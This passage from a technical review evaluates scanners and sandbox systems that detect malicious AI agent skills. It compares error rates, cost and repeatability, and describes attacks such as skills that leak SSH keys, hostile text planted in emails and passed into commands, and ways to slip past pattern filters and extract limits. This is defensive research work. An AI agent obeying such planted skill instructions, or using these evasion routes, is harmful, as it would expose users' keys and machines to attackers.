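On the hardest material, switching from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 made both kinds of error more common, so "stricter" isn't quite the right description of GPT-5.4's behaviour. On the real attacks collected by Liu and colleagues, skill-vetter caught 87.4% with Qwen3.6 and 66.3% with GPT-5.4. The same collection includes 34 skills whose original "malicious" labels Yang and colleagues overturned. The published scores imply that skill-vetter flagged 8 of these with Qwen3.6 and 17 with GPT-5.4.

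An auditor's FPR therefore applies only to a particular combination of scanner, model and prompt. A hub that replaces its scanner's model should measure the rate again before using the new verdicts to quarantine skills.

### Cost and repeatability

More expensive scans weren't more accurate. Yang and colleagues estimated the cost of each scan at commercial prices for model access. Skill-vetter cost about $0.001 per skill with Qwen3.6 and $0.51 with GPT-5.4, but it did worse with GPT-5.4. Across the twelve pairings of auditor and model, those that used more tokens or time tended to have slightly lower F1 scores. The cheapest pairing was skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, at $0.0004 per skill, and the most expensive was AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, at $0.55.

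For a hub of 100,000 skills, one pass of skill-vetter would cost roughly $116 with Qwen3.6 and $50,600 with GPT-5.4. The time spent reviewing flagged skills afterwards matters much more. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the GPT-5.4 version would flag about 24,500 more benign skills than the Qwen3.6 version and catch two or three more malicious ones. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing them would take over 6,100 extra hours.

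Speed can also matter if an author or user is waiting. Most rules-only scans finished within 4 seconds (skillscan-security took 25), while model-based scans took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes.

Language models' output is also partly random, so the same auditor can give the same skill different verdicts. The researchers ran each model-based auditor three times with Qwen3.6 and identical settings, and counted the skills whose verdict changed at least once.

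| Auditor | Skills collected by Liu and colleagues | Range over the other six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% | 1.2–6.3% |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 2.5–11.0% |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% | 11.7–42.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 11.2–31.9% |

If an auditor flags a skill with probability q on each run, the chance that three runs disagree is 3q(1 − q), which is at most 75%, when q is 50%. AI-Infra-Guard's disagreement rate of 64.3% is close to that maximum. The same rate would result if it reached its more common verdict on each skill only about 69% of the time.

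Average scores hide this almost completely. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on those skills had a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs, because verdicts that flipped one way roughly cancelled out those that flipped the other. That is stable enough for comparing scanners, but an honest author's skill can still be held by chance, and an attacker may get a malicious skill through by resubmitting it unchanged. If a malicious skill has a 31% chance of passing each scan, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of three.

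Part of the instability probably comes from the hard cut-offs. A single HIGH finding can decide AI-Infra-Guard's verdict, so a skill can go from blocked to allowed if the model reports a doubtful point in one run but not the next. Reducing the model's randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite Cisco's own measurements of skill-scanner, in which 14% of skills changed verdict over five runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make output as predictable as possible.

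### One scanner, four studies

Several teams have tested skill-scanner, and the false positive rates they measured range from under 1% to well over half. Yang and colleagues and Truong-Le and colleagues both tested it. Yang, Fu and colleagues compared it with their SkillGate gateway, and Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, compared it with their own detector.

| Study | Model | Counts as a flag | Benign skills | Recall | FPR |
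|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | None | CRITICAL finding | 1,500 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | CRITICAL finding | 1,500 | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | None | MEDIUM or above | 1,500 | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | None | Any finding, even informational | 1,500 | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | None | HIGH or above | 591 | 36.1% | 12.0% |
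| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | HIGH or above | 591 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Ou and colleagues | Gemma4 E4B | Default verdict | 4,000 | 90.7% | 46.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | None | Any alert | 60 | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | "Unsafe" verdict | 60 | 85% | 67% |

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the severity threshold. When Yang, Fu and colleagues ran the same scanner on the same 1,500 benign skills at every severity level, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 86.5%. At the loosest setting, the scanner flagged a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones, so a flag was very slight evidence that a skill was benign. Reporting only CRITICAL findings keeps the false-positive rate low, but a scanner set this way misses at least four in five attacks on this benchmark.

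The choice of model also matters, and one comparison nearly isolates its effect. Ou and colleagues tested the scanner on all 4,000 benign skills in MalSkillBench, and Yang and colleagues tested it on a sample of 150 from the same pool. The rules alone flagged 12.0% in the larger test and, going by the published scores, 16 of the 150 (11%) in the smaller one. Adding Qwen3.6 raised the smaller test's figure to 23 skills (15%). In the larger test, adding Gemma4 E4B, a compact model that Ou and colleagues ran on a single graphics card, raised the rate to 46.0%. Qwen3 8B, the model used in the 67% result, is also small. When a scanner can't withdraw findings, any false finding a weak model adds could cause a benign skill to be blocked.

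The false-positive rate also depends on which benign skills are tested. With the same threshold and the same model, Qwen3.6, skill-scanner flagged none of the 68 benign skills in OASB but 14 of the 34 benign skills that Liu and colleagues had originally taken for malware. Truong-Le and colleagues drew two thirds of the benign skills in their corpus from a public list and didn't check them independently. If some of these are risky or worse, part of the 67% isn't error.

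Studies can report conflicting results even when their methods seem to match. Both Yang teams ran skill-scanner 2.0.11 on what appears to be the same set of 150 handmade attacks. Counting only HIGH and CRITICAL findings from the rules, one team measured a recall of 64.7% and the other 6.7%. Neither team explains the difference. Yang and colleagues rebuilt each skill's companion scripts before scanning, while SkillGate is designed for the Markdown files, so the two teams may not have scanned the same material.

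The gap is similar for SkillSpector. Its rules alone caught 95.8% of malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection in one study and 15.9% in the other. NVIDIA may have changed the rules between the two tests, since Ou and colleagues accessed the code in June 2026 and Yang and colleagues tested a version from August.

Ordinary skills from public repositories are the most useful benign samples for a hub deciding how many honest skills it will hold in quarantine. Yang and colleagues took 150 of their 591 benign samples from such a source. Of these, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 flagged 21 (14%) and skill-vetter flagged 8 (5%). Because the sample is small, skill-vetter's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

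### What 22 benign skills can show

The best result in this literature comes from *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language-model reviewer that flagged all 78 malicious skills in a labelled set and none of the 22 benign ones. The reviewer reads a skill's instructions, scripts and configuration without running anything, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious.

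Zero errors on 22 benign skills is only weak evidence of a low FPR. If the true FPR is f, the chance that n benign skills all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 22 and f = 12.7%, that chance is 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the result can't rule out an FPR of nearly 13%, twice that of skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. Hossain and colleagues make the same point with a different formula, which gives about 15%. On a hub with 99,840 benign skills, an FPR of 13% would wrongly flag about 13,000 of them.

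Other figures in the paper are also hard to reconcile with a perfect score. The table of detection results gives the reviewer a precision of 96%, which would require about three false positives. The paper also lists four language models separately as judges, and the share of skills they flagged ran from 35% for Mixtral-8x7B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. If the 95% refers to the malicious skills, Qwen2.5-32B missed about four of the 78. If it refers to all 100 skills, the model must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones.

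The same formula gives the test size a hub would need. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner has reached an FPR of 0.15%, the level needed for half of all flags to be right at 0.16% prevalence, a tester would have to run it on about 2,000 benign skills with no false positives. MalSkillBench, with 4,000, is large enough, but most of the other test sets are too small. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which describes a detector that applies program analysis to instructions and code together, uses 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. Even if the detector flagged none of the benign skills, the 95% upper limit on its FPR would be about 2.5%.

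### Newer detectors

Ou and colleagues wanted an auditor that companies could run on their own machines, without sending private code to an outside service. This requires a small model, and small models perform poorly when given a whole skill at once, so SKILLLITE splits the audit into four steps. First, fixed rules collect suspicious behaviour from every file. The model then reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities that such a skill should need. Next, ordinary code attaches each finding to its surrounding text. Finally, the model decides whether the skill's stated purpose explains the findings.

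The table compares SKILLLITE with the same model, Gemma4 E4B, judging the raw skill directly. Each cell again gives recall, then FPR.

| Benchmark | Model alone | SKILLLITE |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 47.4% / 0.4% | 86.9% / 5.1% |
| SkillTrustBench | 64.0% / 16.3% | 96.1% / 5.0% |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 3.8% / 2.0% | 73.7% / 4.8% |

SKILLLITE's FPR was near 5% on three different collections, which is steadier than skill-scanner's has been. The last benchmark uses the skills from real hubs that Liu and colleagues labelled malicious, including those whose labels Yang and colleagues didn't uphold, so some of the skills SKILLLITE missed there may not be malicious.

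In the same tests, skill-vetter had an FPR of 24% to 51%, compared with 6.3% in Yang and colleagues' tests. Much of the difference probably arises because Ou and colleagues ran it on the small Gemma model and counted its warnings as flags, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only a recommendation not to install.

The step that works out a skill's purpose helped the model catch malicious skills, but it also raised the FPR. When the researchers removed it, recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1% to 29.2%, and the FPR fell from 5.0% to 0.2%. Without a list of expected capabilities, the model seems to have had no basis for calling anything out of place, so it missed most malicious skills.

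Evidence from rules doesn't always have this effect. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave static findings to their own model-based reviewer, its false positives fell from 21 to 3 of the 60 benign skills, but its recall dropped from 68% to 35%. The results may differ because their rules came from general malware collections, while SKILLLITE's include checks made for agents, such as one for instructions to bypass the user's approval.

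If 0.16% of a hub's skills are malicious, SKILLLITE's three sets of results imply a precision of 2.4% to 3.0%, so nearly all the skills it flags would still be benign. SkillWard, an open-source auditor in the same comparison, would have a precision of about 11% at that prevalence. It flagged only 0.8% of the benign skills in MalSkillBench and caught 60.7% of the malicious ones, but its recall on attacks from real hubs was 7.1%.

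*SkillScreen* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a compact decision model built to miss as few malicious skills as possible. The model failed on unfamiliar benign skills in one test set, SkillFortifyBench, which consists of very short synthetic skills, each with a single block of shell commands. In the malicious versions, the block might delete log files and open a folder's permissions to everyone. SkillScreen gave every benign skill a score of at least 0.998 out of 1, so no practical threshold could have separated them from the malicious ones.

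SkillScreen may still be useful alongside a general-purpose model, because the two miss different malicious skills. In the same evaluation, all five trained versions of SkillScreen caught 346 of the 419 malicious skills that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed. One of these made the agent run a "warm-up" script without asking the user. But the false positives of SkillScreen and GPT-5.5 overlap at least in part. Both flagged a skill that helps users find other skills, which was labelled benign but sends the name of the user's computer to a remote address.

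## An experiment with graded responses: warn, quarantine or block

The tests described so far count flags and passes, so they can't show how much a milder response would reduce the harm to an honest author. SkillGate, the gateway that Yang, Fu and colleagues published in July 2026, can allow a skill, warn about it, quarantine it or block it. It runs on a developer's computer and screens skills for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The team tested it on 1,650 labelled skills and recorded how severe each false alarm was.

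### From download to verdict

A benign skill might contain instructions for using a company's image-upload service. Its documentation might include a sample request with a small picture written in base64, an encoding that turns any file into a long string of letters and digits. Programs often use base64 to send pictures, but attackers also use it to hide commands.

The first stage is interception. When a developer types the usual installation command, `npx skills add`, the request goes to a small program that SkillGate has placed ahead of the real installer. SkillGate downloads the package, joins all its Markdown files into one text and checks that text before the installation can continue. (It can also intercept skill files while an agent is running.)

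The joined text leaves out bundled scripts. This may matter less than expected, because in the malicious skills Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in executable code. But a skill like better-polymarket, which has one malicious line deep in working search code, could pass unnoticed.

In the second stage, SkillGate compares the text with 530 patterns drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. If nothing matches, it allows the skill in about 0.14 seconds, without calling a language model. It allowed two thirds of the files in the test this way. It doesn't allow the image skill at this stage, because the skill's base64 string matches the rule for encoded payloads.

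The third stage is a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which receives only the matched passages. SkillGate sends it up to 20 extracts of 500 characters each, with a total limit of 8,000 characters. In the test, this cut the model's input by 77% compared with sending whole files. But the image skill's encoded picture can easily fill an entire extract, so the model receives a block of unreadable text without the paragraph that explains it. Suppose the model returns "suspicious" with a confidence of 0.6.

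A policy then maps the label and confidence to a response. The default confidence cut-offs are 0.7 to block a "malicious" skill and 0.5 to quarantine a "suspicious" one. Weaker findings lead only to a warning or no action. The image skill is over the quarantine cut-off, so the installation stops, and SkillGate logs the confidence, the matched patterns and the extract.

### What the model's review buys and loses

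The test set had 1,500 benign skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones, covering eight kinds of attack, that the benchmark's author wrote by hand. SkillGate's developers also tested the filter without the model and the model without the filter. The figures for the two versions that use the model are averages over three runs.

| Version | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Recall | FPR |
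|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 135 | 406 | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| Filter, then model on extracts (SkillGate) | 115 | 17 | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| Model on every file in full | 121 | 26 | 80.4% | 1.76% |

The model cleared 389 of the 406 benign skills that the filter had matched, but it also cleared 20 of the 135 malicious ones. SkillGate's developers call this trade-off strongly favourable, though it may not be at the benchmark's own ratio of benign to malicious skills. There, the model released about 19 benign skills for each attack it let through. Under the illustrative costs used earlier (1,000 for a missed attack, 3 for holding a benign skill), the missed attack outweighs the benefit of releasing those 19 skills. On a hub where 0.16% of skills are malicious, however, the same rates mean the model would release more than 1,200 benign skills for each attack it let through, which makes its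 review clearly worth having.

SkillGate missed 35 attacks. Fifteen matched no pattern and so never reached the model, which reviewed the other 20 but judged them acceptable. Reading whole files caught only five or six of the missed attacks, which suggests that missing context was not the main cause. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in skill-vetter. In 151 of its 177 misses, the model detected the malicious instructions but dismissed them, most often because the skill contained no executable code to carry them out.

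At these rates, a flag from SkillGate multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by 68. A hub of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones would get about 1,250 flags. Of these, 123 would be correct, a precision of 9.8%. That is far better than the 2.3% calculated for skill-vetter, but skill-vetter's rates came from seven collections, some of them harder. Yang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.97 for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 on a sample that includes the same 150 handmade attacks and an equal number of benign skills. SkillGate's recall and FPR would give it an F1 of about 0.86 on such a mix.

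The FPR of 1.13% is also an average of three runs that varied considerably, flagging 7, 24 and 20 benign skills, or between 0.5% and 1.6%. SkillGate's developers attribute the variation to borderline cases that the model classifies inconsistently, but they add that the provider may have updated the model during the three weeks of testing. The counts fit an update fairly well. Only 26 different benign skills were flagged across the three runs, so the runs with 24 and 20 must have shared at least 18, which is a lot of overlap if the model was only being inconsistent on borderline cases. If an update caused the change, the average of 17 flagged skills mixes results from two versions of the model and doesn't describe either.

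### Three blocks or sixteen stopped installations

Of the 17 benign skills flagged in an average run, about 3 were rated CRITICAL, none HIGH, 13 MEDIUM and one LOW. If a company blocks at HIGH or above and quarantines at MEDIUM, it wrongly blocks about 3 of 1,500 benign skills, or 0.2%. ClawVet, a scanner with 54 handwritten patterns, rated 296 of the same 1,500 skills HIGH or CRITICAL.

The MEDIUM group consists mostly of skills like the image example, with base64 text in code samples or in the documentation of an online service. Encoded text can conceal a command but isn't an attack in itself, so a MEDIUM rating is sensible. However, the rating was chosen in advance, and the figure of three depends on it. NVIDIA's SkillSpector rates obfuscation HIGH, which would turn most of the 17 false positives into blocks even though the model's judgments stayed the same.

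The figure also depends on choosing the response by severity, whereas SkillGate's default cut-offs use the label and the confidence. The severity rule would quarantine a skill with a MEDIUM finding that the model labels malicious with 0.8 confidence, but the default policy would block it. The published results count severities and don't include how many of the 17 each default response would have caught.

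SkillGate aborts an installation whether the verdict is quarantine or block, so someone who tries to install the image skill doesn't get it in either case. Under the severity rule, it therefore stops about 16 of 1,500 legitimate skills, more than five times the three it blocks. SkillGate's developers describe those three as the blocks that users would see, which implies that quarantining the other 13 does little harm. This is hard to accept for installations, since users don't get the quarantined skills either.

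A developer who installs 50 skills a year would be wrongly stopped only about once every two years, but a company with 1,000 such developers would have to deal with about ten wrongly stopped installations a week.

Quarantine is less disruptive than a block only if a reviewer looks at the skill and releases it. SkillGate's log should help, since it shows the flagged passage. For the image skill, a reviewer could decode the string, see a picture and release the skill within a minute or two, far less than the 15 minutes assumed earlier. Other cases would be harder. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously in a sandbox, they declined to call 605 of them malicious, but they had the complete code and a record of what each skill had done. A developer in the middle of another task has only an extract and is eager to resume work.

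The experiment measured none of this because it ended at SkillGate's verdict. It included no reviewer, release or waiting time, so it doesn't show how many of the 13 quarantined skills would have been released, or how many of those would have been malicious. Even a good reviewer may tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated people approving an agent's actions and found that, past a certain volume, sending them more cases let more dangerous ones through, although the simulation assumed the fatigue.

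### What a lower threshold costs

A company can also move the confidence threshold. To rank files, SkillGate's developers convert the model's answer into a single score. If the model labels a file malicious, the score is the model's confidence, and otherwise it is 1 minus that confidence. A file that matched no pattern scores 0. At the default threshold of 0.70, SkillGate flags a file only when the model has fairly high confidence that it is malicious. A threshold of 0.14 would also flag a file the model labeled harmless with 0.8 confidence, because that file scores 0.2.

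Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.14 raised recall from 76.9% to 82.4% and the FPR from 1.13% to 1.33%. In the test, that meant about eight more attacks caught for three more benign skills flagged, which looks like a bargain. But the test set had only ten benign skills for each malicious one. At other prevalences, the price of each extra catch is

extra benign skills held per extra malicious skill caught = ((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence) × (rise in FPR ÷ rise in recall)

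At 0.16% prevalence, this is 624 × (0.20 ÷ 5.5), or about 23. The next table compares this step with the steps before and after it, and adds the 12% prevalence of the ClawHavoc campaign.

| Step | Benign skills held per extra catch, at 0.16% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|
| From no auditor to SkillGate at 0.70 | 9 | 0.1 |
| From 0.70 to 0.14 | 23 | 0.3 |
| From 0.14 to the filter alone | 2,100 | 25 |

With the same illustrative costs as before, it is worth holding up to about 330 benign skills for each additional malicious skill caught. Lowering the threshold is easily worthwhile by this measure, provided that reviewers do release the benign skills. Dropping the model and holding everything the filter matches would hold far too many benign skills in quiet periods, but even that would be worthwhile during a campaign.

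The figure of 23 is rough because it rests on three additional benign files, and the number of false positives differed by 17 between two runs. With six additional files instead of three, it would have been about 45. SkillGate's developers also chose the 0.14 threshold by maximizing F1 on the test files, so it probably slightly overfits them. They set the 0.70 threshold beforehand on separate data.

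They conclude that companies don't need to tune the threshold, because the FPR stays below 5% at almost any setting from 0.06 to 0.99. That may be reasonable for a developer who installs a skill occasionally, but on a hub with 99,840 benign skills, an FPR of 5% instead of 1.13% would put about 3,900 more of them in quarantine.

### Attackers who know the rules

SkillGate's developers assume that attackers haven't studied its rules, and none of the 150 handmade attacks was designed to evade it specifically. This assumption matters more for SkillGate than for an auditor whose model reads every file, because a skill that matches no pattern never reaches SkillGate's model. Some of the handmade attacks still got through because their contents were encoded in ways the patterns don't cover, such as with invisible zero-width characters.

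The limit on extracts is another weak point. When SkillGate's developers reduced it from 20 to 5, recall fell only from 76.9% to 76.2%, so in these attacks the harmful passage is usually among the first few matches or is revealed by other parts of the skill. An attacker who knew about the limit could place the passage after those first matches and avoid leaving other clues.

Recall on real malware is unknown because the test contains no skills from ClawHavoc or any other campaign. The auditors that Yang and colleagues tested generally scored lower on real skills than on synthetic ones. SkillGate's developers also did not try a second model, although replacing the model in skill-vetter had changed its FPR fivefold.

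The benign half of the test is more realistic, but it too comes from a single benchmark. *MaliciousSkillBench* shows how much an FPR can rise on skills from new sources. Its best text classifier, which learned from labelled skills, wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same sources as the training skills, and 62.4% when they came from new ones. SkillGate has no classifier trained in this way, so its FPR may well rise less. But even a rise to 5% on a hub's own skills would cut its precision at 0.16% prevalence from 9.8% to 2.4%.

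## Sandbox experiments: judging a skill by what it does

All the auditors described so far judge a skill by reading its files. An auditor can instead install the skill in a sandbox, give an agent a task that fits the skill's description, and record what happens. The record can show what is unclear from the files, such as where a script sends its data, but it covers only what happened during the test.

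### What a sandbox run records

The agent's own log is a poor record of what a skill does. *AgentSpy* (2026), a system that monitors agents at the operating-system level, describes a run with a compromised skill in which the log contained only one tool call, which had finished successfully. The system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) showed the same command opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an outside server.

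Truong-Le and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try out each skill in an isolated container for up to five minutes, using harmless dummy inputs. They recorded the agent's output, the system calls and processes, the network traffic, and a comparison of the files before and after the run. They told the agent to skip anything unsafe, such as running unknown code from the internet, and to note what it skipped and why, so some attacks may appear in the record only as steps the agent refused to take.

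A sandbox can test ordinary malware by running it, but when a skill's attack is a sentence in SKILL.md, an agent has to load the skill and follow it. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes how to do this with bait. If an earlier scan suggests that a skill steals SSH keys, the tester puts a fake key where the real one would be and asks the agent to do routine work on a private code repository. The fake key contains a marker unique to that run. If the marker appears in outgoing traffic, the key has leaked, whatever the agent reports.

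### Remarks, instructions and acts

Suppose the output from testing a CSV summariser includes the sentence "I did not send the user's file to an outside server." The agent may have refused an instruction in SKILL.md to send the file. But it may only be describing its own caution, in which case we learn nothing about the skill from the sentence.

Truong-Le and colleagues therefore trace each such statement to its origin. An instruction found in the skill's files counts as evidence of dangerous intent, even if nothing left the machine. An upload shown in the network record counts as an observed act. A statement supported by neither gets little weight. The same check protects a security skill whose documentation describes attacks in order to prevent them.

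An agent's refusal to run a skill can help show that the skill is malicious. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes report-brief-sync, which looked like a helper for tidying up reports. The agent read the skill's script, found code for sending the agent's own login data to a remote server, and declined to run it. There was no network request, so an auditor that watched only the traffic would have passed the skill. Lan and Xiao's system labeled the result "harmful blocked", which it keeps separate from "harmful executed", and counted the skill as malicious.

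### From evidence to a score

Truong-Le and colleagues turn these distinctions into numbers. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The detector multiplies the points by a factor for the quality of the evidence, and then applies any limit. The main categories are:

| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remark with no concrete source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
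| Unexecuted intent, weakly supported | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Intent traced to a specific command, path or passage in the skill | 0.70 | – |
| Clearly dangerous operation in the skill, blocked by the agent | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| Act observed in the sandbox | 1.00 | – |
| Observed act with several independent records | 1.15 | – |

The detector then combines the patterns:

score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the other patterns + bonus)

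The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on the number of independent groups of evidence. Suppose a skill has patterns worth 70, 40 and 40 after these adjustments, and a bonus of 5. The 70 could come from a high-severity instruction in SKILL.md that the agent never carried out (100 × 0.70). The score is 70 + 0.1 × (40 + 40) + 5 = 83. Adding the patterns at full value would give 150, so the 0.1 weight keeps many minor findings from scoring like a major one.

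The score of 83 is far above the malicious threshold of 35, but like other scanners' scores, it isn't a probability. Truong-Le and colleagues calibrated the detector on 560 other skills and didn't test how much the results depend on the particular multipliers and limits.

A group of language-model agents, led by Qwen3.5 122B, reaches a verdict by weighing the score together with the skill's text, matches from static rules and published reports of known attacks. A high score can decide the verdict early, but a low score alone doesn't clear the skill.

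### What the run-time evidence added

The researchers gave the same language-model reviewers different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

| Evidence given to the reviewers | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
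| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Contents, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The sandbox record reduced both missed malicious skills and false positives, which static findings alone did not do. When reviewers already had the record, adding static findings helped them catch five more malicious skills without flagging any more benign ones.

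The reviewers may have benefited from the sandbox agent's opinion of the skill as well as from the skill's observed behaviour. The agent, Opus 4.8, was probably the most capable model in the experiment, and its output included its reasons for refusing actions. An operation it blocked could score at least 85 even though the operation never happened. Giving the reviewers Opus 4.8's comments on the files, without a sandbox run, would have separated the two effects, but the experiment had no such condition.

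The comparison with skill-scanner is even less exact. The full system and skill-scanner each caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills (85% recall), but skill-scanner flagged 40 benign skills and the full system flagged only 5. However, skill-scanner was using the small model Qwen3 8B and has done much better with other models. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the difference can't be credited to their system's design alone.

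One of the five false positives was research-lookup, a skill that sends questions to an online service. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold. Two weak patterns at the cap of 25 would produce that score (25 + 0.1 × 25). In their report, the reviewers described the installation command as a benign setup step but also listed it as remote code execution. They treated the service's API key as stolen data. The final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92.

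A skill with such contradictory findings is an obvious candidate for quarantine. The system can refer a skill to a person if the verdict is still undecided after three rounds of investigation, but it referred none of the 140 test skills and was confident in its wrong verdict on research-lookup.

### Was it the skill or the agent?

If an agent deletes a file while using a skill, the skill may have caused it, or the agent may have done it anyway. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by running each test four times, with and without the skill in each of two environments. One environment has only the files the task needs, and the other also contains bait. Anything that also happens without the skill is discarded. A remaining action counts against the skill only if it was completed, the skill's contents explain it, and the advertised task didn't require it.

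Their system detected 96.1% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the benign ones. On MalSkillBench, the figures were 94.7% and 2.3%. Without the comparison runs, the average false positive rate across the two collections rose from 3.2% to 10%. That increase is plausible, but its size is imprecise because most percentages in that part of the study are multiples of 4, which suggests each came from about 25 skills.

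*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines vulnerabilities that honest authors create by mistake. It shows how often an attack can succeed without using the skill's own code. The attacker is an outsider who plants hostile text in something the agent reads, such as an email. If a careless script passes that text into a command, the attacker can run code on the user's machine. This report calls such a skill risky rather than malicious.

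The researchers scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and flagged 848 for code that might have this weakness. They reviewed the code by hand and confirmed the weakness in 315 (37.1%). They then tested a random sample of 200 flagged skills with a live agent, which ran the planted attack in 97 cases. But in 95 of these, the agent had copied the hostile text into its own command line, and the attack ran before the skill started.

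To isolate the skill's role, they repeated the successful attacks with a tool that passes text to the skill without interpreting it as a command. Only 10 attacks (5.0% of the sample) then reached the skill's own weak point.

| What happened with the live agent | Weakness confirmed in code | No confirmed weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ran at the skill's own weak point | 10 | 0 |
| Attack ran, but not there | 31 | 56 |
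| Attack reached the code, but needed software was missing | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill stopped it | 3 | 15 |
| Agent never delivered it to the code | 13 | 54 |
| Total | 70 | 130 |

The 37.1% is a share of all 848 flagged skills, while the 5.0% is a share of the 200 tested. Code review confirmed a weakness in 70 of those 200 skills (35%), and the agent triggered it in 10 (5%). Only one in seven confirmed cases therefore led to an attack through the skill itself.

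Attacks succeeded against 56 skills in which reviewers had confirmed no corresponding weakness, so a successful attack is not enough to blame the skill. A skill that survives can still be vulnerable, because this agent seldom reached the weaknesses. When the researchers bypassed the agent and fed hostile input directly to 22 flagged skills, 21 of the attacks worked.

The 5.0% is a lower bound, since the researchers didn't retest the 18 skills with missing software. It also comes from a single agent built on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. A newer model might refuse more attacks, or it might get more of the skills to work and so reach more of the weak points.

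Observing a skill's behaviour in a sandbox doesn't reveal its author's intent. Li, Ying and colleagues' system labelled a skill called oura-briefing malicious. According to its documentation, the skill asks before it deletes temporary files, but it deleted the test files without asking and did so again in a repeat test. The files remained when the skill was absent. Still, a careless author could have written the same script. Liu and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they reviewed real skills after sandbox runs. Most of the skills they declined to call malicious were legitimate tools with powerful functions, such as password managers.

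### Behaviour that never appears

A sandbox run can miss an attack because nothing in the test triggered it. A necessary file may be absent, or the user's request may lead the agent to take different steps. Li, Ying and colleagues tested a version of their system that ran skills without first reading them for suspicious passages to target. It flagged no benign skills, but its recall was only 8% on one collection and 4% on the other. By reading a skill first, a tester can learn which files to provide and which requests to make. A sandbox is therefore a good way to follow up on a scanner's findings, but a poor replacement for the scanner.

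Some attacks also leave little to record. In *MalSkillBench*, attacks carried by code typically left six or seven matching traces in files, processes or network traffic. Attacks made only of instructions left none in the system calls, so the benchmark relied on a language model to judge the agent's replies. For instance, if a skill makes an agent slip false claims into its answers, every file and network connection can look normal, so the auditor must again rely on a language model's judgment.

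For these reasons, a run without visible harm shouldn't count as evidence that a skill is safe. *From Instructions to Exploits* treats a suspicion as confirmed if the harm occurs, and as refuted only if the agent demonstrably reached the suspicious operation, under complete monitoring, without the harm occurring. Any other result is inconclusive, including a crash, a timeout or an agent's refusal to use the skill. Li, Ying and colleagues have a similar "unresolved" verdict, and Lan and Xiao have "uncertain". These verdicts are natural grounds for quarantine, since another run with better preparation may settle the question. Lan and Xiao's system automates some of this by diagnosing a failed run, repairing the test setup and trying again.

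Attackers can also write skills to pass inspection, and Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test their system against skills adapted to evade it.

### Repeated runs and small samples

Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in the sandbox once and reused the saved record for both versions of their system that needed it. This made the comparison between those versions fair, but left unknown how much the results depended on chance. The agent chooses what to try, so another run could have produced different evidence. In their study of vulnerabilities, Li, Guo and colleagues repeated the 97 successful attacks with the same kind of tool, and 5 failed.

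Running a skill several times makes it easier to catch an attack that appears only some of the time, just as resubmitting a skill makes it easier for an attacker to get past an inconsistent scanner. But three runs cost three times as much as one, and if a single bad result is enough for a flag, a harmless skill has three chances to be wrongly flagged.

The small number of benign test skills is a more serious limit on what these experiments can show about quarantine. Five false positives in 60 is an FPR of 8.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. On a hub with 99,840 benign skills, that would mean roughly 3,000 to 18,000 wrongly flagged. Lan and Xiao's system caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged 4 of 50 benign ones, so the plausible range for its FPR is about as wide.

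The next table applies the measured rates to a hub where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

| System and test collection | Recall | FPR | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues, full system | 85% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| Lan and Xiao | 88% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| Li, Ying and colleagues, SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
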